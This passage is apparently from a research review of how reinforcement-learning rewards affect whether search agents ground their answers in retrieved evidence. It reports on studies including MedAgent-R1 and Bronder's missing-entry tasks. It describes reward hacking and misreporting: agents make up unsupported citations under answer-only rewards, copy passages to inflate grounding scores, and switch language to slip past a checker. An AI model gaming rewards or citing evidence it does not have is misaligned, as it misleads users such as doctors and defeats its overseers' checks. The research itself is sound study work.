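The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, and none of the 12 comparisons with the original model showed one that large. The uncertainty range for every set rules out an improvement of 7 points, but three of the ranges include a decline of more than 7. The only statistically clear difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model.

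The agents had to answer from five fixed passages and could not search, which was unfamiliar to them. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The result therefore applies to how the agents cite passages they are given, and their citations might be better or worse when they choose their own passages.

### Two worlds behind the same prompt

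Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, instead kept the visible evidence the same and changed the hidden truth. Suppose a passage gives a deadline of 30 days for furnished apartments and 21 for unfurnished ones, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind the tenant rents. "30 days" is right if the apartment is furnished and wrong if it is unfurnished, but it is unsupported in both cases because the assistant has the same evidence.

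In each of Bronder's tasks, the model sees a table of five candidates and must decide whether exactly one of them meets certain conditions. One relevant entry is missing. Under the prompt's rules, a missing entry is unknown, and the model can look it up with a single call. Every prompt has two hidden completions of the table. In one, exactly one candidate qualifies, so naming that candidate is right. In the other, there is not exactly one qualifying candidate, so the same answer is wrong.

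A program can detect unsupported answers without knowing the true value of the missing entry. It tries every possible value. If the correct answer changes with the value and the model named a candidate without looking up the entry, the model's answer is unsupported.

In a test of 64 such tasks, Qwen3 32B gave 21 unsupported answers, 10 wrong and 11 right by accident. Its accuracy was 84% (54 of 64), but only 67% of its answers (43 of 64) were supported. When the program supplied the missing entry, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones. In a larger run, the same model gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 attempts. Gemma 4 31B gave none, because it looked up the missing entry every time.

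Bronder then replayed the 33 cases from the point where the model had answered. The replies to the model differed by a single character, whose meaning the prompt had explained. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the reply gave evidence against it, and kept it in all 33 when the reply gave evidence for it. A reply of the same length that contained no information changed none of the answers, so the new evidence, and not just the chance to answer again, caused the withdrawals.

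These tasks are artificial and use invented tables, so the model's unsupported answers were guesses or faulty inferences, not facts recalled from training. The design would work less neatly for the deposit deadline. A model that remembers the 30-day rule would always be right in the world where the law gives 30 days and always wrong in the other, and only the first world is likely to appear in an ordinary test.

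## What happens when training rewards only right answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model tries each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Training questions, like ordinary test questions, usually cover only cases where the remembered answer is right. If the program scores only the final answer, training rewards the same right but unsupported answers that a multiple-choice test misses. An attempt that recalls a 30-day deadline and makes up a justification earns the same full marks as one that finds the deadline in the housing code. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) calls one such route to a right answer "fortunate hallucination". Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about tests that reward guesses.

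### When equal rewards discourage the use of evidence

Equal rewards don't necessarily teach a model to stop looking things up. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, work out when they will. In GRPO, a common training method, the credit *A* for an attempt depends on how its reward *R* compares with the other attempts at the same question:

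$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *μ* is the average reward of the *n* attempts and *σ* is their standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a share *p* of the attempts retrieved text containing the answer. The total credit of those attempts is

$$\sum_{\text{text found}} A_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the accuracy of the attempts that found the text minus the accuracy of the rest. If memory is poor, Δ is large and training encourages the search for evidence. If the model does just as well from memory, Δ is zero and the encouragement disappears.

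Say four of eight attempts at the tenant's question retrieve the housing code and four retrieve only the passage about disputes. If all eight answer "30 days", none is better than average, so none gets any credit. If one of the four with the code misreads it and answers "21 days", Δ is −0.25. The attempts with the code then get total credit of about −1.5, and those without it get about +1.5. Liu, Chen and colleagues caution that the formula describes total credit, not the whole effect of a training step. Still, it suggests the danger is greatest on questions models can already answer from memory, which include many medical exam questions.

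### More right answers, fewer supported claims

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested a medical search agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent can search clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts up to eight times per question. It then summarizes the evidence, citing a numbered search result for each claim, and gives its answer.

The model first learned this format from 38,000 worked examples written by larger models. Chen, Zhang and Cai kept only examples with right answers and, on average, well-supported claims. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 12,000 other questions. In the answer-only version, the reward came from a script that compared the model's option letter with the answer key, or looked for "yes", "no" or "maybe".

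They measured accuracy on four of the five question sets in MIRAGE. To measure support, they took 800 of those questions and had three physicians write the claims that a good evidence summary should contain. GPT-5.5 judged how well each summary matched the physicians' claims. It also judged the fabrication rate, which is the share of claims that cite nothing or whose cited results don't support them.

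| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Match with physicians' claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Then rewards for right answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Then rewards for right answers with support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. The same happened with a model twice the size, whose fabrication rate rose from 15.2% to 30.5%. An overall quality score would have hidden the problem, because the average of five ratings rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 while the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

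"Fabrication" is a misleading name, because a true claim from memory counts as fabricated if it has no supporting citation. The fabrication rate also includes claims in wrong answers, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that are right but unsupported.

One question asks for the best first treatment for a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who has had a heart attack. The answer-only agent searched once, found a guideline and correctly chose metformin with empagliflozin. It gave a citation for only one of its three evidence claims. In another, it stated that empagliflozin cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The drug actually cut those events by 14%, and the 38% reduction was in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who believed the claim would greatly overestimate one benefit of the drug, but the agent still earned the full reward.

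### A reward that requires support

The third version of the agent earned credit for a right answer only if every claim in its summary passed a support check. A separate entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another, scored each claim *c* against the search results it cited. The claim's score *s(c)* was the highest probability of support from any one of those results, or 0 if it cited nothing. The support reward was

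$$r_{\text{support}} = \begin{cases} \text{the average of } s(c) & \text{if every } s(c) > 0.7 \\ -0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the total reward was

$$R = r_{\text{answer}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{support}} > 0] + 0.5\, r_{\text{support}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{search}} - 0.1\,\frac{\text{searches}}{8}$$

The term in square brackets is the gate, which equals 1 if the support reward is positive and 0 otherwise. The last two terms reward relevant search results and discourage needless searches.

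Without those two small terms, a right answer whose claims score 0.9 on average gets a reward of 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. A right answer with one unsupported claim gets −0.25, which is less than the 0.45 for a wrong answer with fully supported claims. An answer-only reward would give both right answers 1 and the wrong answer 0.

The gate accounted for much of the reduction in fabrication. With the support term but no gate, the fabrication rate was 12.8%, because a right but unsupported answer still earned 0.75 before the small terms were added. Adding the gate cut the rate to 4.7% without lowering accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also reports that rewards for faithful reasoning improved both faithfulness and accuracy, so the two goals need not conflict.

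The gated agent also did better on 1,000 health consultations. GPT-5.5 rated its safety at 64.5 out of 100, compared with 51.3 after answer-only training and 50.5 after the worked examples.

### Replacing the evidence

A supported claim may still come from the model's memory, and Chen, Zhang and Cai acknowledge that their reward can't make the model use the evidence. They therefore tested separately whether the model depended on the search results. In one run they replaced every result with one retrieved for a different question, and in another they removed the results.

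| Accuracy | Normal results | Irrelevant results | No results | Loss with irrelevant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% | 8.4 points |
| Answer-only reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% | 5.2 points |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% | 16.6 points |

The gated agent's answers depended much more on what it retrieved, though the exact losses are uncertain. Chen, Zhang and Cai describe the test as covering the 800 questions, but the scores with normal retrieval results are averages from the full accuracy tests, which contain about 7,000 questions. If the 800 questions are harder or easier than the rest, every loss is off.

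Comparing agents within each of the last two score columns avoids this problem. With no search results, the answer-only agent scored 9.9 points higher than the agent trained only on worked examples, but in normal use it scored only 4.9 points higher. Rewarding right answers apparently made the model better at answering medical questions from memory, which is useful but isn't the purpose of a search agent.

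The gated agent scored lowest when the search failed. It was prompted to say when the evidence was insufficient, so it may have lost some marks for appropriate caution, but the accuracy figures don't separate caution from error. With a poor search step, the gated agent could give fewer right answers than the answer-only one.

### When the reward resembles the test

The gated agent's fabrication rate may look better than it should, because the reward and the metric define fabrication in nearly the same way. Both compare a claim with the results it cites, and both fail a claim without a citation. Using GPT-5.5 for the metric and a different model for the reward prevents the gated agent from exploiting one judge's quirks, but it was still trained to meet this definition, and the answer-only agent was not.

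Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, mostly because the model began copying from the passages. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its score for including the expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

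*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with a medical agent whose reward combined correctness and support. The agent's answers shrank from 394 characters to 130. After the researchers penalized short answers, 98% of its responses involved no search. They then added a bonus for searching. Under a later set-up with search limits, the model switched to Chinese, which the English-language checker could not handle properly. The agent's support score was 86.1%, but it came from the same checker that had supplied the reward.

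MedAgent-R1 shows fewer signs of this. An agent could pass the gate by writing one safe sentence, but it would miss most of the physicians' claims. MedAgent-R1's match with those claims rose to 82.6. After reinforcement learning, the wording of its summaries overlapped only slightly more with the evidence. Physicians who didn't know which agent they were rating gave its use of evidence 4.32 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the answer-only agent.

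Two physicians checked 300 cited claims and rejected 29.9% of the answer-only agent's and 5.2% of the gated agent's. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so these percentages don't estimate the overall rates, but they suggest that missing citations don't explain the whole difference between the agents. The improvement is probably real, but 4.7% is best read as the gated agent's result on a test it was trained to pass.

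This objection applies less to the harm from answer-only training, because that reward did not check for support. Some of the rise from 16.5% could have come from the agent losing a habit it learned from the worked examples, which had passed a support check. But the answer-only agent also did worse than the original Qwen model with ordinary retrieval, which had a rate of 17.7%.

A reward could also directly target the model's dependence on retrieved evidence. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) rewards steps the model would be less likely to take without that evidence. It reports better performance on seven benchmarks and less reliance on the model's priors.

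### Training on multiple choice

*Beyond Multiple Choice* examined a related problem, which is whether rewarding the right option teaches a model to rely on the options. Liu, Li and colleagues trained two models that read both text and images, without any retrieval. They trained one version of each on multiple-choice questions and another on the same kind of questions rewritten for free-text answers, a method they call ReVeL. These are the average scores on four benchmarks:

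| Model and training | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| 3B model, before training | 36.6% | 21.3% |
| 3B model, multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% |
| 3B model, rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| 7B model, before training | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| 7B model, multiple choice | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| 7B model, rewritten questions | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Training on multiple choice raised multiple-choice scores by about four points but lowered free-text scores. In a smaller comparison, most of the free-text losses were under one point, though the 7B model fell from 21.4% to 17.1% on one benchmark. Training on rewritten questions produced similar multiple-choice gains and also improved free-text scores.

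Rewriting the questions removes the incentive to exploit the options, but a right free-text answer from memory still earns the full reward. To study this, Liu, Chen and colleagues used Search-R1's method to train a 3-billion-parameter model that could search Wikipedia freely. They counted how many of its right answers appeared in the text it retrieved.

| Share of right answers whose retrieved text contained the answer | Before training | After training |
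|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (125 questions) | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| MuSiQue | 88.3% | 71.8% |
| Average of seven question sets | 75.0% | 76.9% |

Accuracy rose on all seven datasets, but support fell sharply on two. Bamboogle is small, and average support barely changed, so answer-only training doesn't reduce support everywhere. Support is also measured by matching words, which can miss support in yes/no questions and wrongly count a passage that only mentions the answer.

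### Why another comparison found no change

Khan and Bhuyan found that three search agents trained on right answers were about as likely as their original model to move a citation to a passage with planted words. This is consistent with the MedAgent-R1 result because the two experiments measured different things. An agent can add more claims from memory while choosing its citations as carelessly as before. Khan and Bhuyan also discarded any answer that didn't have exactly one citation per sentence, so their results could not include uncited claims, which count as fabricated in the MedAgent-R1 test.

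The training differed too. MedAgent-R1 started from a model that had just been trained to write cited summaries, so answer-only rewards could erode that skill. Khan and Bhuyan's agents started from the general Qwen model and trained mostly on short factual answers.

An agent's freedom to choose its evidence may matter most. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, whereas the MedAgent-R1 agents decided what to search for and when to stop. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, the share of Bamboogle questions for which the agent retrieved the answer fell from 35.2% to 19.2% after training, a kind of change that a test with fixed passages can't detect.

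Search-R1, which appears in both comparisons, showed no detectable change with fixed passages. In the MedAgent-R1 test, where it could search, its fabrication rate was 25.2%, compared with 17.7% for the original model with ordinary retrieval. This fits the idea that freedom to search matters, but the two models saw different evidence, and Search-R1 had no medical training.

A decisive experiment would give every agent the same starting model, training questions, number of training steps, document collection, search tool and answer format. Three agents would differ only in what earned a reward: the right option, the right free-text answer, or a right answer with support. A fourth would learn from worked examples on the same questions, without reinforcement learning. Khan and Bhuyan call this last comparison the most valuable one missing from their study, because without it nobody can tell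 whether the reward or the extra training caused a change.

The evaluator would then test each agent twice on the same questions, once with fixed passages and once with free search. For each answer, the evaluator would record whether it was right, whether the retrieved text supported it, and whether it changed when the evidence changed. People would grade a sample of answers for support, so that the result didn't depend on a check similar to the reward. If support fell only with free search, the answer-only agents would have learned to gather less evidence. If it also fell with fixed passages, they would have become worse at using the evidence they were given.
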